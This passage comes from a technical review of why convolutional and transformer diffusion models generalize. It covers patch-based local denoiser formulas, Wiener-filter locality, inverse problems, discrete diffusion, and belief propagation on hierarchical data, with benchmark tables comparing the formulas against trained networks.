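| U-Net | FashionMNIST | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| U-Net | CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| U-Net | CelebA | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

This is much stronger evidence than a match in average quality, because the formula predicts individual images that are not in the training set. Fitting the patch size is unlikely to account for the agreement, because it adds only one number per noise level, which contains no information about any particular image. However, the agreement does depend on how many generation steps the networks use. The table uses 150, and with 20 the ResNet's r² on CIFAR-10 falls from 0.95 to 0.90. Kamb and Ganguli have no theoretical explanation for this.

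The U-Net trained on CelebA is the exception in the table, since the formula without equivariance fits it better. Its receptive field reaches the image edges from every pixel, so it can compute absolute position anywhere in the image. Position is also informative in CelebA, because eyes and mouths are always in similar places. The ResNet can't locate pixels near the center this way, and the faces it generated were less structured.

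The formula also predicts some of the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula produced the same errors from the same noise. Late in generation, the patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, so whether a region becomes a sleeve depends only on its immediate surroundings, not on how many sleeves the image already has.

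### Attention, capacity and softer patches

Most practical diffusion models have attention layers, which violate the assumption of locality. Kamb and Ganguli compared the formula with a publicly available U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR-10, using the patch sizes they had fitted to the ResNet. The median r² was 0.77, against 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. Often the network seemed to turn part of the predicted mosaic into a coherent object and smooth out the background. In one example from their conference slides, it generated a dog with three eyes, located where the mosaic had similar features. Local matching thus seems to influence these models too, but the formula does not explain how attention makes the objects coherent.

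The formula also assumes that the network is large enough to represent the best local denoiser. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained variants of a U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA faces. With the usual three pooling layers, the network generated fairly realistic new faces. With two, the faces were distorted. Adding a fourth enlarged the receptive field, and the network mostly copied its training images. These results fit the theory, because a local denoiser becomes the ideal denoiser once its patches cover the whole image.

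Levine and Weiss then changed the U-Net without changing its receptive field. Filters that wrap around the image edges made the network ignore position, as the theory predicts. Reducing the number of channels made the faces blurry, and nothing in the formula corresponds to this. Levine and Weiss conclude that locality alone cannot explain why diffusion models generate realistic new images, and that the architecture as a whole has to suit the data.

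A patch with a sharp boundary is also a crude description of what a network uses, because it weights all the pixels inside equally and ignores the rest. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, replaced such patches with smoothly varying weights in three closely related formulas. After they fitted the weights to a network trained on CIFAR-10, all three formulas predicted the network's denoised images more accurately, especially at medium noise levels. The improvement shows that the sharp boundary causes part of the error. However, because the weights come from the network's own outputs, these formulas are further from a prediction based on the architecture alone.

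### Deblurring and other inverse problems

In an imaging inverse problem, the measurement is y = Ax + z, where A is a known operation such as blurring the image or deleting part of it, and z is noise. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers*, extend the formula to this case. If the network receives y directly, the best local and equivariant estimate is

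f_i(y) = Σ_k Σ_j w_{k,j} x_{k,j}, with w_{k,j} proportional to exp(−‖y_(i) − (Ax_k)_(j)‖²/(2σ²)).

For deblurring, this means comparing the measured patch with blurred training patches and averaging the central pixels of the sharp originals. A more general version covers networks that receive the measurement after an approximate inverse of A has been applied to it. Applying the inverse can help when part of the image is missing, because it removes the noise from the missing region, but in deblurring it can amplify the noise.

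The formula closely resembles non-local means, a 2005 denoising method that replaces each pixel with an average of pixels whose surroundings look similar. Non-local means takes similar patches from the noisy image itself, while the formula takes them from the training set.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on denoising, deblurring and filling in a missing 15-by-15-pixel square. They used 10,000 training images from each of three collections, including faces from FFHQ, all at 32 by 32 pixels. With 5-by-5 patches, the networks' outputs matched the formula's to about 25 decibels or better, a typical difference of at most 5.6% of the brightness range. With 11-by-11 patches, the match exceeded 20 decibels in most cases.

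Nguyen and colleagues modified these networks to be strictly local and equivariant, with receptive fields of 5 to 11 pixels and filters that wrap around. Their results therefore show that training comes close to the best denoiser within these constraints, but not that unmodified networks satisfy them. The restriction is severe for some tasks, such as filling in a missing 15 by 15 square. In the middle of the square, a 5 by 5 patch contains no part of the picture, so the network can only fill in something close to an average color. The architecture determined the patch size, so it did not have to be fitted. One of the three networks was a fully connected network applied to each patch separately, and it also matched the formula, so the agreement depends on locality and on using the same rule everywhere, not on the details of convolutional layers.

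The networks matched the formula less closely on test images with little noise. Training constrains a network only near noisy versions of its training images, and at low noise these cover a small part of the space. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that agreement falls as the measurement becomes less probable under the training distribution. Larger patches have the same problem, because a 5 by 5 color patch contains 75 numbers and an 11 by 11 patch contains 363, while the number of training patches stays the same. Networks trained on faces also stayed fairly close to the formula on CIFAR-10 images, although at low noise agreement was about 3 decibels lower than on faces.

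Part of the remaining difference comes from the networks' bias toward smooth functions. Nguyen and colleagues imitated this bias by averaging the formula's output over small random changes to its input. For faces with little noise, the smoothed formula was 1 to 3 decibels closer to the network's output and about 1 decibel closer to the true image. A theory based only on locality and equivariance therefore leaves out a bias that improves denoising.

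Most of these experiments used tiny images because the formula is slow to compute. It took about 0.7 seconds to denoise one image, compared with 4 milliseconds for a network. Nguyen and colleagues also checked some cases at 64 by 64 and 128 by 128 pixels. They tested the reconstruction of knee scans from a quarter of the usual magnetic resonance measurements as well, and the agreement was at least 28.6 decibels on test scans. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, give the sum over all training patches as a reason to look for a simpler theory. Their theory describes only how correlations between distant pixels build up early in generation, and they find the predicted growth in a toy example and on MNIST.

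### Not the posterior mean of any distribution

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for almost every training set, the local and equivariant denoiser is not the ideal denoiser (the posterior mean) for any distribution of clean images, including one over all possible mosaics.

The proof uses the fact that a posterior mean has a symmetric Jacobian, so input pixel j must affect output pixel i exactly as much as input pixel i affects output pixel j. For the local denoiser, the effect of j on i depends on the patch around i, and the effect of i on j depends on the patch around j. These patches overlap but are not identical, and changing a pixel that belongs to only one of them can change one effect without changing the other. The two effects therefore cannot always be equal.

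A diffusion model that uses this denoiser therefore does not follow the gradient of any log density. One can describe its final images as mosaics, but the usual argument that better denoising brings a model closer to a target distribution does not apply.

### Pixels with discrete values

Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, derived a version for images whose pixels take one of K separate values. Noise leaves each pixel unchanged with probability α and otherwise replaces it with a random value. The best local and equivariant denoiser again compares patches, but now it counts the pixels that differ. Each differing pixel divides a training patch's weight by

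1 + αK/(1 − α),

which is 9 for K = 8 and α = 0.5.

Bechara and colleagues compared this formula with CNNs trained on 5,000 images. On CIFAR-10 with eight possible pixel values, the two agreed on a pixel's most probable value 92% of the time with 3 by 3 patches, 89% with 5 by 5 patches and 82% with 7 by 7 patches. As in the continuous case, agreement probably fell because the training set covers a smaller share of the possible patches as they grow.

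The theory works less well for masked diffusion, in which noise hides pixels instead of changing them. The best denoiser uses only training patches that match every visible pixel exactly, and it is undefined if none match. Trained networks still make sensible predictions when this happens. Bechara and colleagues imitate this by also allowing inexact matches and fitting the penalty for each differing pixel to the network. This brought the formula closer to the networks in all the cases they report except MNIST with 3 by 3 patches, but the penalty no longer follows from locality and equivariance.

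## Whether locality comes from the architecture or from the images

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the locality of convolutional denoisers to their architecture, but they had to measure the patch size at each noise level in trained networks. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that locality comes from correlations between pixels in the training images, and that these correlations also determine the size and shape of the patches.

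Both groups measure locality with the sensitivity field, the row of the denoiser's Jacobian that shows how strongly each input pixel affects one output pixel.

### The best linear denoiser

Suppose that the images have mean zero and the denoiser has to be linear. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions u_1, …, u_d along which the images vary without correlation, with variances v_1, …, v_d. Multiplying the noisy coefficient in direction i by a factor a gives an expected squared error of

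(1 − a)² v_i + a² σ²,

which is smallest at a = v_i/(v_i + σ²). Applying this factor, which has the same form as in the shrinkage methods described earlier, in every direction gives the classical Wiener filter. For Gaussian images, no nonlinear denoiser can do better.

The effect of input pixel j on output pixel q is

W_{qj} = Σ_i v_i/(v_i + σ²) u_i(q) u_i(j),

which depends on the images and the noise level but not on any network. As σ goes to zero, every factor approaches 1 (provided that the images vary at least slightly in every direction). Because the directions are perpendicular, the sum then approaches 1 for j = q and 0 for every other pixel, so the sensitivity field shrinks to a single pixel. Under strong noise, only the directions with the largest variance contribute much. In photographs these are slow waves across the image, which make the field wide.

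Two neighboring pixels with variance 1 and correlation 0.9 are enough to show the effect. Their sum and difference, scaled to length 1, have variances of 1.9 and 0.1, which gives these weights:

| Noise variance | Weight on the pixel itself | Weight on its neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0098 | 0.0088 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

When the noise is weak, the neighbor adds little because the pixel's own value is reliable. Strong noise leaves both values with little information, but the neighbor is then almost as informative as the pixel itself.

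### Sensitivity fields of trained networks

Lukoianov and colleagues compared this formula with a U-Net without attention layers and with a diffusion transformer, a denoiser built mainly from attention layers. After training on CIFAR-10, both networks had sensitivity fields that shrank as the noise fell and resembled those of the Wiener filter. The transformer has no built-in bias toward nearby pixels, so its locality must have come from training.

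The comparison is visual, and it depends on how one measures the field. Networks trained to predict the noise had fields that also shrank at high noise. Lukoianov and colleagues suspect this shrinkage is a numerical artifact, so they used networks that predict the clean image instead.

On CelebA-HQ, a dataset of centered and aligned faces, the shape of the U-Net's fields depended on the position of the output pixel. The fields followed correlations between distant parts of the face, such as the two eyes, rather than forming simple patches.

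In the most direct test, Lukoianov and colleagues planted a correlation by adding a letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, always in the same place but in a random color, with each color value between −γ and γ. This leaves the average image unchanged but makes the pixels of the W vary together. If the W covers m pixels, it adds a variance of mγ²/3 in one direction of each color channel. With γ = 0.1 and 100 pixels, the added variance is 0.33 in that direction but only 0.0033 in each pixel. A U-Net trained on these images developed W-shaped sensitivity fields once the noise was weak compared with the planted signal.

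This shows that a U-Net's architecture does not force it to be local. The result doesn't extend to every CNN, because if a network's receptive field is 17 pixels wide, its output at one position cannot depend on a pixel 20 positions away, whatever the training images contain.

### A benchmark of formulas

Lukoianov and colleagues turned their account into a formula for generating images. For each output pixel, they keep the input pixels whose weight in the corresponding row of the Wiener filter is above 2% of the largest. These pixels replace the square patch in Kamb and Ganguli's local formula. The new formula does not use equivariance, because matching patches from other positions did not improve the results.

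The table compares the formulas with U-Nets that started from the same noise, using the average r² over 128 images. The comparison includes a 2024 model by Niedoba and others, which takes its patch shapes from the measured sensitivity of a network. A negative r² means the formula predicts the pixels less accurately than their average would.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | AFHQv2 (animal faces) | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
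|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | −1.24 | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Niedoba's 2024 model | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Second trained U-Net | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The Wiener filter does surprisingly well for a method that uses only the covariance of the training images. On CIFAR-10, Niedoba's 2024 model does better than the filter on r² but worse on mean squared error.

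The new formula is sensitive to its one adjustable number, a threshold. In a separate test, raising the threshold from 2% to 5% increased r² from 0.67 to 0.77 on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 0.41 to 0.07 on FashionMNIST. The main comparison also used the 2% threshold on CIFAR-10 but gave an r² of 0.59 instead of 0.67, and the paper does not explain the difference.

### Why the same formula scores 0.95 and 0.30

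Kamb and Ganguli reported an r² of 0.95 for their ResNet and 0.90 for their U-Net on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.30 in this benchmark, but the tests differed in almost every respect.

| | Kamb and Ganguli | Lukoianov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 8-layer ResNet, or U-Net with three scales | U-Net with four scales |
| Channels | 256 in the ResNet, 64 to 256 in the U-Net | 128 to 512 |
| Receptive field | 17 by 17 pixels in the ResNet, whole image in the U-Net | whole image |
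| Class label as input | yes | none mentioned |
| Generation steps | 150 for the network, 20 for the formula | 10 for both |
| Reported r² | median of 100 images | average of 128 images |

Both groups fitted the patch sizes to their own networks, so a poor choice of patches is unlikely to be the main cause. However, the fitted sizes differed. For the larger U-Net, the best patches covered the whole image in the first three of the ten steps, and at that size the formula can only average shifted training images. The ResNet's receptive field was too small for such patches. Receptive field size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the U-Net of Kamb and Ganguli also had a receptive field that covered the image.

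Kamb and Ganguli also left out normalization layers, which can carry information across the whole image, and used only training patches from the requested class. Their networks generated images in more steps, which had raised the ResNet's r² by 0.05. The choice between averages and medians matters less, because the two can differ by at most one standard deviation, which was 0.13 for the formula in the later benchmark.

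The two groups may also have calculated r² differently. Kamb and Ganguli describe their values as correlations. A squared correlation is never negative and ignores overall differences in brightness and contrast, whereas the measure in the later benchmark penalizes these differences. Neither paper isolates all these factors, so how much each contributes is still unknown. The 0.95 result applies to a small network with a strictly limited receptive field, not to convolutional diffusion models in general.

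### How far the two accounts are compatible

Kamb and Ganguli's formula gives the best denoiser for any choice of patch, regardless of why the network is local. The correlations studied by Lukoianov and colleagues can therefore provide the patch shape, which the original theory did not specify.

Equivariance can also come from the images. If every shift of an image is equally likely, the covariance between two pixels depends only on their displacement, so the covariance matrix is circulant and the Wiener filter is a convolution. Aligned faces violate this assumption, which fits Kamb and Ganguli's finding that the formula without equivariance worked better for their U-Net on CelebA.

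Lukoianov and colleagues conclude that the architecture is secondary. U-Nets did poorly on the scrambled faces of Kadkhodaie and colleagues, which is evidence against this conclusion because scrambling only reorders the entries of the principal components and leaves the error of the Wiener filter unchanged. The images may determine which sensitivity field is best, but the architecture still affects how well a network can learn it. The planted W was probably easier to learn than the scrambled faces because it added a single nonlocal pattern to otherwise ordinary photographs.

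### Locality in diffusion transformers

An, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, found no harmonic bases in transformers that worked directly on pixels. The Jacobian's eigenvectors were sparse and irregular whether the network had trained on 10 images or 100,000.

The attention maps, which show how much each position draws on every other, did change with the size of the training set. With 10 training images, all positions drew on much the same combination of inputs, but with 100,000, each position drew mainly on its neighbors. This supports the view that transformers learn locality from the images.

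An and colleagues then built locality into the networks by restricting attention in the first six of twelve layers to windows of 3 to 13 pixels. They trained the networks on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 images. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank at all three training-set sizes, on six data sets. With 10,000 images, the generated images also improved, but with 100,000 their quality was about the same or slightly worse. One would expect this pattern if a network with built-in locality doesn't have to learn it.

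The missing harmonic bases are consistent with the similar sensitivity fields of U-Nets and transformers. Lukoianov and colleagues averaged the fields over 32 samples, while An and colleagues examined the Jacobian for individual images. Two networks can respond alike on average but adapt differently to each image. The Wiener filter cannot represent such adaptation because its field is the same for every image.

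### One family of formulas

Niedoba and colleagues place the patch formulas in one family, which they call filtered posterior mean collections. Each member combines several weighted averages of training images, with the weight of image x_k proportional to

exp(−Σ_j q_j (y_j − x_{k,j})²/(2σ²)).

The numbers q_j set how much each pixel counts in the comparison. Setting all of them to 1 gives the ideal denoiser, and setting them to 1 inside a patch and 0 outside gives a local one. A second set of weights combines the averages into output pixels. We must also choose which images to average. Including shifted copies corresponds to equivariance.

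As the previous section described, using weights q_j between 0 and 1 brought the formulas closer to trained networks. Lukoianov and colleagues had proved that weights of 0 and 1 are enough for the best denoiser that can use a given set of pixels, but a network may learn a different denoiser. Niedoba and colleagues also found that combining several averages for each output pixel helped, most of all with the formula of Lukoianov and colleagues, which uses only one.

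Researchers tested the choice of images by adding shifted, rotated, rescaled, mirrored or artificially generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set. Every kind helped at low noise, where the patches are small. At higher noise, only mirrored and generated images helped consistently. A shifted photograph still provides good examples of small textures, but it may be implausible as a whole picture.

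They also ran a new benchmark with 1,000 starting noises and a different network. On CIFAR-10, the r² values were:

| Model | r² |
|---|---|
| Kamb and Ganguli, local only | 0.58 |
| Kamb and Ganguli, local and equivariant | 0.66 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.69 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 |
| Niedoba and colleagues, fitted weights and generated images | 0.76 |
| Second trained network | 0.93 |

Equivariance improved the local formula in this benchmark, although Lukoianov and colleagues had found no benefit from it in theirs. Their formula scored only 0.38 on animal faces, half its score in their own benchmark. The rankings of these formulas evidently depend on the network and on implementation details. On CIFAR-10, a second trained network was a much better predictor than any formula in both benchmarks, so trained networks share some behavior that none of the formulas captures.

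### When a local denoiser can be accurate

A network can be local and still inaccurate, so we also need to ask how much accuracy a denoiser loses by ignoring distant pixels. According to Kamb and Ganguli, *Learning multi-scale local conditional probability models of images* (Kadkhodaie et al., 2023) had already identified locality as a constraint on convolutional diffusion models but did not try to predict individual images.

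Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*, give a criterion that depends only on the data. Let A be a pixel of the noisy image, B a surrounding ring of width r, and C everything outside the ring. The conditional mutual information is

I(A : C | B) = H(A, B) + H(B, C) − H(A, B, C) − H(B),

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It measures how much C reveals about A when B is already known. If it is zero, the density factors as p(A, B, C) = p(A, B) p(C | B). The second factor does not contain A, so the score at A is the gradient of log p(A, B) and depends only on the pixel and its ring. A local denoiser then loses nothing.

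If the conditional mutual information is small instead of zero, it bounds the error of undoing one local noise step. Suppose that it falls as e^(−r/ξ), where ξ is called the Markov length. Hu and colleagues prove that over N steps and K pixels, local denoisers achieve a total error below ε if r is at least of order

ξ ln(NK/ε).

With ξ = 1, N = 100, K = 784 and ε = 0.1, this is about 14 pixels, ignoring the constant. Extending 14 pixels from the center already covers an MNIST image, so the guarantee is informative only for larger images.

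They then estimated the conditional mutual information on MNIST, with noisy images of the form (1 − t)x + tz and noise z of variance 1. It was small when t was near 0 or 1 but large when t was about 0.3 to 0.4. With little noise, the ring almost determines the pixel, and with pure noise, distant pixels carry no information about it. In between, the ring is too noisy to determine the pixel's value, but the image as a whole still helps predict it.

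Hu and colleagues tested whether this matters for generation by combining a U-Net that used the whole image with networks limited to 7 by 7 patches. The local networks alone produced no recognizable digits. When the global network was used only for t between 0.2 and 0.5, and the local networks for the rest, the digits looked as good as those from the global network alone. Swapping the two made many digits unrecognizable.

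This result is compatible with the Wiener filter, whose field is widest at the highest noise levels, because the weights in a wide field can be small. In the example with two pixels, the neighbor's weight is 0.0088 at the highest noise level, 0.28 at the middle one and 0.04 at the lowest, so ignoring the neighbor changes the output most at the middle level.

Gottwald, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Diffusion Models*, calculate how much locality in the data reduces the number of examples needed. They assume that each variable of the clean data depends directly on only a few neighbors, and that the density is smooth and log-concave, and so has a single peak. Adding noise creates direct dependence between distant variables, but they prove that this dependence decays exponentially with distance.

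A denoiser limited to radius r then has two main sources of error. Ignoring distant variables causes an error that falls exponentially with r. Learning from n examples causes an error that falls, up to logarithmic factors, as

n^(−2γ/(D_r + 2γ)),

where D_r is the number of variables within the radius and γ measures smoothness. For γ = 1, halving the second error takes about 45 times as much data with 9 variables and 2^513 times as much with 1,024. A larger radius reduces the first error but increases the second, so the best radius grows with the training set, though very slowly. On a two-dimensional grid, it grows at most as the cube root of log n, so going from 1,000 to a million examples increases it by about 26%.

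This trade-off is a reason to build in locality even when the data are only approximately local. The assumption of a single peak excludes most image collections, including MNIST, which has ten kinds of digit. Gottwald and colleagues extend the method to mixtures of local distributions, which can have several peaks.

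## Denoising and generation of hierarchical data

A denoiser that matches small patches can generate a top with three sleeves. To avoid such errors, a network has to infer what the whole image contains and use that to set each pixel's value. For data from a hierarchical grammar such as the random hierarchy model, an exact and efficient algorithm does this, and its structure closely resembles that of a U-Net.

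### Belief propagation on a small tree

Belief propagation computes the probability of every symbol in a tree from noisy observations of the lowest level. An example is the small grammar used earlier, with equally likely classes and rules. Class 1 can produce PQ or RP, and class 2 can produce PR or QQ. P can produce ab or ca, Q can produce bb or ac, and R can produce cb or ba.

Suppose the first of four noisy symbols is clearly a and the last is clearly b. Judged separately, the second symbol has a 60% probability of being c and 40% of being b, and the third has an 80% probability of being c and 20% of being b.

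An upward pass goes from the input to the class.

1. The first pair is either ab, which comes from P and has weight 0.4, or ac, which comes from Q and has weight 0.6. The second pair is cb, from R, with weight 0.8, or bb, from Q, with weight 0.2.
2. Class 1 can explain these pairs only as PQ, with weight 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Class 2 can explain them as PR or QQ, with weight 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. The probability of class 2 is therefore 0.44/0.52, or 85%.

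A classifier can stop here, but a denoiser also needs a downward pass to return this information to each symbol.

3. The first feature can be P if the second is Q or R, so the rest of the tree supports P with weight 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. It can be Q only if the second is also Q, which has weight 0.2.
4. Multiplying by the first pair's own weights gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for P and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for Q. The probability of P is then 77%, and so is the probability that the second symbol is b.

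The evidence from the first pair alone favored c, but the evidence from the rest of the tree reverses this. Step 3 leaves out the first pair's own evidence to avoid counting it twice, and reuses the second pair's weights from step 1. A network that imitates the downward pass must therefore keep the results of the upward pass.

Belief propagation is fast even for large trees. With 1,024 input symbols, two branches per node and two rules per symbol, each class can produce 2^1,023 different inputs, but the algorithm visits each of the 1,023 nodes above the input only twice.

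### How a U-Net can perform both passes

Mei (2025), in *U-Nets as Belief Propagation*, shows that the parts of a U-Net correspond to the steps of this algorithm. Let h_v be the list of log weights for the possible states of node v, based on the pixels below it. The encoder, the half of the U-Net that shrinks the feature maps, computes

q_v = F(h_v) and h_parent = sum of q_v over the parent's children,

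where F converts log weights for a node into log weights for its parent. The decoder, the half that enlarges the maps again, computes

b_v = G(b_parent − q_v) + h_v,

starting from b = h at the top of the tree. Here b_v contains the log weights based on all the pixels, and G converts log weights for a parent into log weights for its child. Subtracting q_v removes the node's own evidence before G is applied, and adding h_v restores it afterwards.

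| Belief propagation | U-Net |
|---|---|
| Combine the evidence from all children of a node | Pooling |
| Pass a node's result to all its children | Upsampling |
| Reuse results of the upward pass | Direct connections from encoder to decoder |
| Apply the same rules throughout a level | Weight sharing |

The encoder alone is a classifier, so an ordinary CNN is enough for recognition, but denoising also needs a decoder. Small networks can approximate F and G because both consist of exponentials, sums and logarithms.

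Mei also bounds the number of examples needed. If each node has two states and the same number of children c, with c at least 3, a mean squared error of ε² requires at most on the order of

classification: L² c d⁴/ε⁶

denoising: L² c d⁸/ε⁶

examples for d pixels and L levels, up to logarithmic factors. These bounds avoid the curse of dimensionality, but they are far too large to be practical. For a 32 by 32 image with four children per node, the parts of Mei's more precise bounds that depend on image size and depth are d² × 9^L, or about 6 × 10^10, for classification and d² × 324^L, or about 4 × 10^18, for denoising. They are upper bounds, and Mei expects that a better analysis could lower them.

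Mei's assumptions exclude the random hierarchy model. They require a node's children to be independent given the parent's state, and every parent state to allow every child state. In the small grammar, P can produce ab or ca, so an a in the first position forces a b in the second. The theorem's "convolutions" are small networks that act on each node separately. The theorem also assumes an idealized learner that finds the best fit among all suitable networks, so, as Mei acknowledges, the analysis misses cases in which a grammar is too hard for gradient descent to learn.

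### The class changes abruptly and the details gradually

In a forward-backward experiment, researchers add a chosen amount of noise to an image and then let a diffusion model remove it. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) uses belief propagation to predict the result for the random hierarchy model. In this model, each of v features can produce any one of m groups of s features.

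Let p be the average probability that the upward pass gives to the correct symbol on one level. Averaging over the random rules, they find that the probability on the next level is about

p′ = [p^s + f (1 − p^s)(m − 1)/(mv − 1)] / [p^s + f (1 − p^s)],

where f = m/v^(s−1) is the fraction of possible groups that the grammar uses. The table applies this formula repeatedly for v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, starting from two similar noise levels.

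| Levels above the input | Less noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 25% |
| 2 | 41% | 21% |
| 4 | 54% | 14% |
| 6 | 74% | 6% |
| 8 | 90% | 3% |
| 10 | 97% | 3% |

If the starting probability is above about 29%, evidence accumulates until the class is almost certain, but below that threshold the probability falls to chance, which is 1/32, or about 3%. The change between these outcomes becomes sharper as the tree grows taller, and in an infinitely tall tree it is a phase transition.

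The transition exists only if sf is less than 1. An error in any of a group's s symbols goes undetected if the resulting group is also valid, which happens with a probability of about f. Small errors therefore grow or shrink by a factor of about sf per level. In the example, sf is 0.5, so small errors roughly halve at each level. If sf is greater than 1, even slight noise eventually makes the class unrecoverable.

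Low-level features have no such threshold. In the right-hand column, the class is lost even though each input symbol still has a 25% probability of being correct, eight times the chance level. So the regenerated sample can belong to a new class but contain parts of the old one.

Sclocchi and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a diffusion model that received no class labels. They regenerated 10,000 images from different noise levels and compared each result with the original in every layer of a trained ConvNeXt classifier. The similarity of the classifier's outputs dropped sharply when regeneration started from around halfway through the noising process. Similarity in the early layers declined smoothly, and at noise levels beyond the sharp drop it was higher than in the later layers. In one case, a dog became a jaguar that kept the dog's paws and ears.

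An abrupt change of class is weak evidence for a hierarchy by itself, because data that form separate clusters without a hierarchy can also produce such a change. Low-level features that survive in images of a new class are stronger evidence, because Sclocchi and colleagues report that simple cluster models do not reproduce this.

### Related parts change together

If a high-level feature changes, many of the symbols below it change at the same time. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) measured the size of these blocks by

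χ = Σ_i Σ_j C_ij / Σ_i C_ii,

where C_ij is the covariance between changes at positions i and j over repeated regenerations. If all positions change independently, χ is 1. If they change in independent blocks of k positions that always change together, χ is k.

For the random hierarchy model, theory predicts that χ peaks at the class transition, where changes reach the highest levels of the tree. Correlations between neighboring pixels alone do not produce such a peak. In a Gaussian random field, which has these correlations but no hierarchy, the distance over which changes are correlated keeps growing until the image is pure noise.

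The researchers regenerated each of 344 ImageNet images 128 times. They divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid and used a pretrained vision encoder to measure how much each patch's content had changed. χ peaked 60% to 70% of the way through the noising process, where the class also changed in this experiment. This matches the hierarchical model rather than the Gaussian field. The match is only qualitative, because a 7 by 7 grid is too coarse to measure precisely how the blocks grow and because the class changed nearer the halfway point in the earlier experiment.

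### Local rules come first in training

These predictions assume a denoiser that already has the grammar. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) estimate how many examples a diffusion model needs to learn the grammar.

When noise corrupts a single symbol, denoising means predicting that symbol from all the others. The prediction depends only on the symbol's neighbors in its own group and on the corresponding neighbors at each higher level. With groups of s = 2 symbols and L = 10 levels, it depends on 10 features instead of 1,023 symbols. As in classification, the network can discover these features by grouping synonyms, which have the same correlation with the corrupted symbol.

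For rules on level ℓ, counting from the input, the typical correlation is 1/√(v³m^(ℓ+2)). With n training examples, the sampling error is about 1/√(v²mn). The correlation is therefore detectable when

n > v m^(ℓ+1).

The lowest level is easier because the network only has to memorize the vm valid groups. For v = 16, m = 4, s = 2 and four levels, the estimates are:

| Level of the rules | Symbols they coordinate | Examples needed |
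|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 16,384 |

This grammar can produce about 17 billion strings, so learning all the rules takes only a tiny fraction of them. With less data, the model should produce strings that are correct locally but not globally. Even a network whose receptive field covers the whole image could therefore make the kind of mistake that small patches cause.

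Favero and colleagues trained convolutional U-Nets whose filters matched the groups, then checked 1,024 generated strings against the rules on each level. The networks learned the levels in the predicted order, and the number of training examples needed to learn level ℓ grew as m^(ℓ+1). The derivation assumes that a network learns a rule once the correlations are detectable. The experiments support this assumption but do not prove it.

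They also trained a U-Net with attention layers on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. During training, they compared the statistics of generated and real images in each layer of a trained classifier. The statistics converged first in the early layers and later in the deeper ones. After 10,000 steps, the generated images contained object-like parts that did not yet fit together. The network had seen roughly a million images by then, each only once, so the order of convergence reflects the amount of data as well as the training time.

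Features that a network learns later may also depend more on its particular training set. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained a transformer on a similar grammar with 16 symbols per string and used belief propagation to compute the exact denoiser. Networks trained on separate data first learned the same coarse structure. As they began learning finer features, they diverged from one another, each toward its own training examples, while still getting closer to the exact denoiser.

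### Why local denoising fails while the class is undecided

Hu and colleagues found that generating MNIST digits requires information from the whole image mainly at medium noise. *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) later connected this finding to the noise levels at which the class is decided.

They again divide the image into a small region A, a surrounding ring B and the rest C, and let S be the class. Their main assumption is that the class accounts for at least a fraction α of the conditional mutual information, the measure of how much C adds to what B reveals about A:

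I(A : C | B, S) ≤ (1 − α) I(A : C | B).

For example, stripes at one end of an animal predict stripes at the other end because both indicate a zebra. Under this assumption, Liu and colleagues prove that α I(A : C | B) can exceed neither of two quantities:

- the class information in the clean region and ring, minus what remains in the noisy ring
- the class information that remains in the whole noisy image

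With little noise, the first quantity is small if the ring identifies the class about as well as the clean pixels did. With very strong noise, the second quantity is small because even the whole image contains almost no information about the class. Distant pixels can matter only at intermediate noise levels, when the ring has lost information about the class but the whole image still has some.

The assumption does not hold for every label. If S is the number of objects in an image, knowing it can make distant regions more informative about each other. To support the assumption for ordinary descriptions, Liu and colleagues restricted Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image transformer, to local attention between image patches. Giving the model a text description reduced the difference between its local and global predictions by 21% to 24% on average. The reduction is in the assumed direction,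 but most of the difference remained. The theorem also does not show that the two ranges of noise are equally wide.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, had already measured both effects in Stable Diffusion 3 and in DiT-XL trained on ImageNet. Removing the class or text description changed each model's predictions most at nearly the same noise levels as restricting its attention did. This is not a direct test of convolutional denoisers, because both models are transformers and information can still spread between patches through successive layers of local attention.

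### Photographs have no known tree

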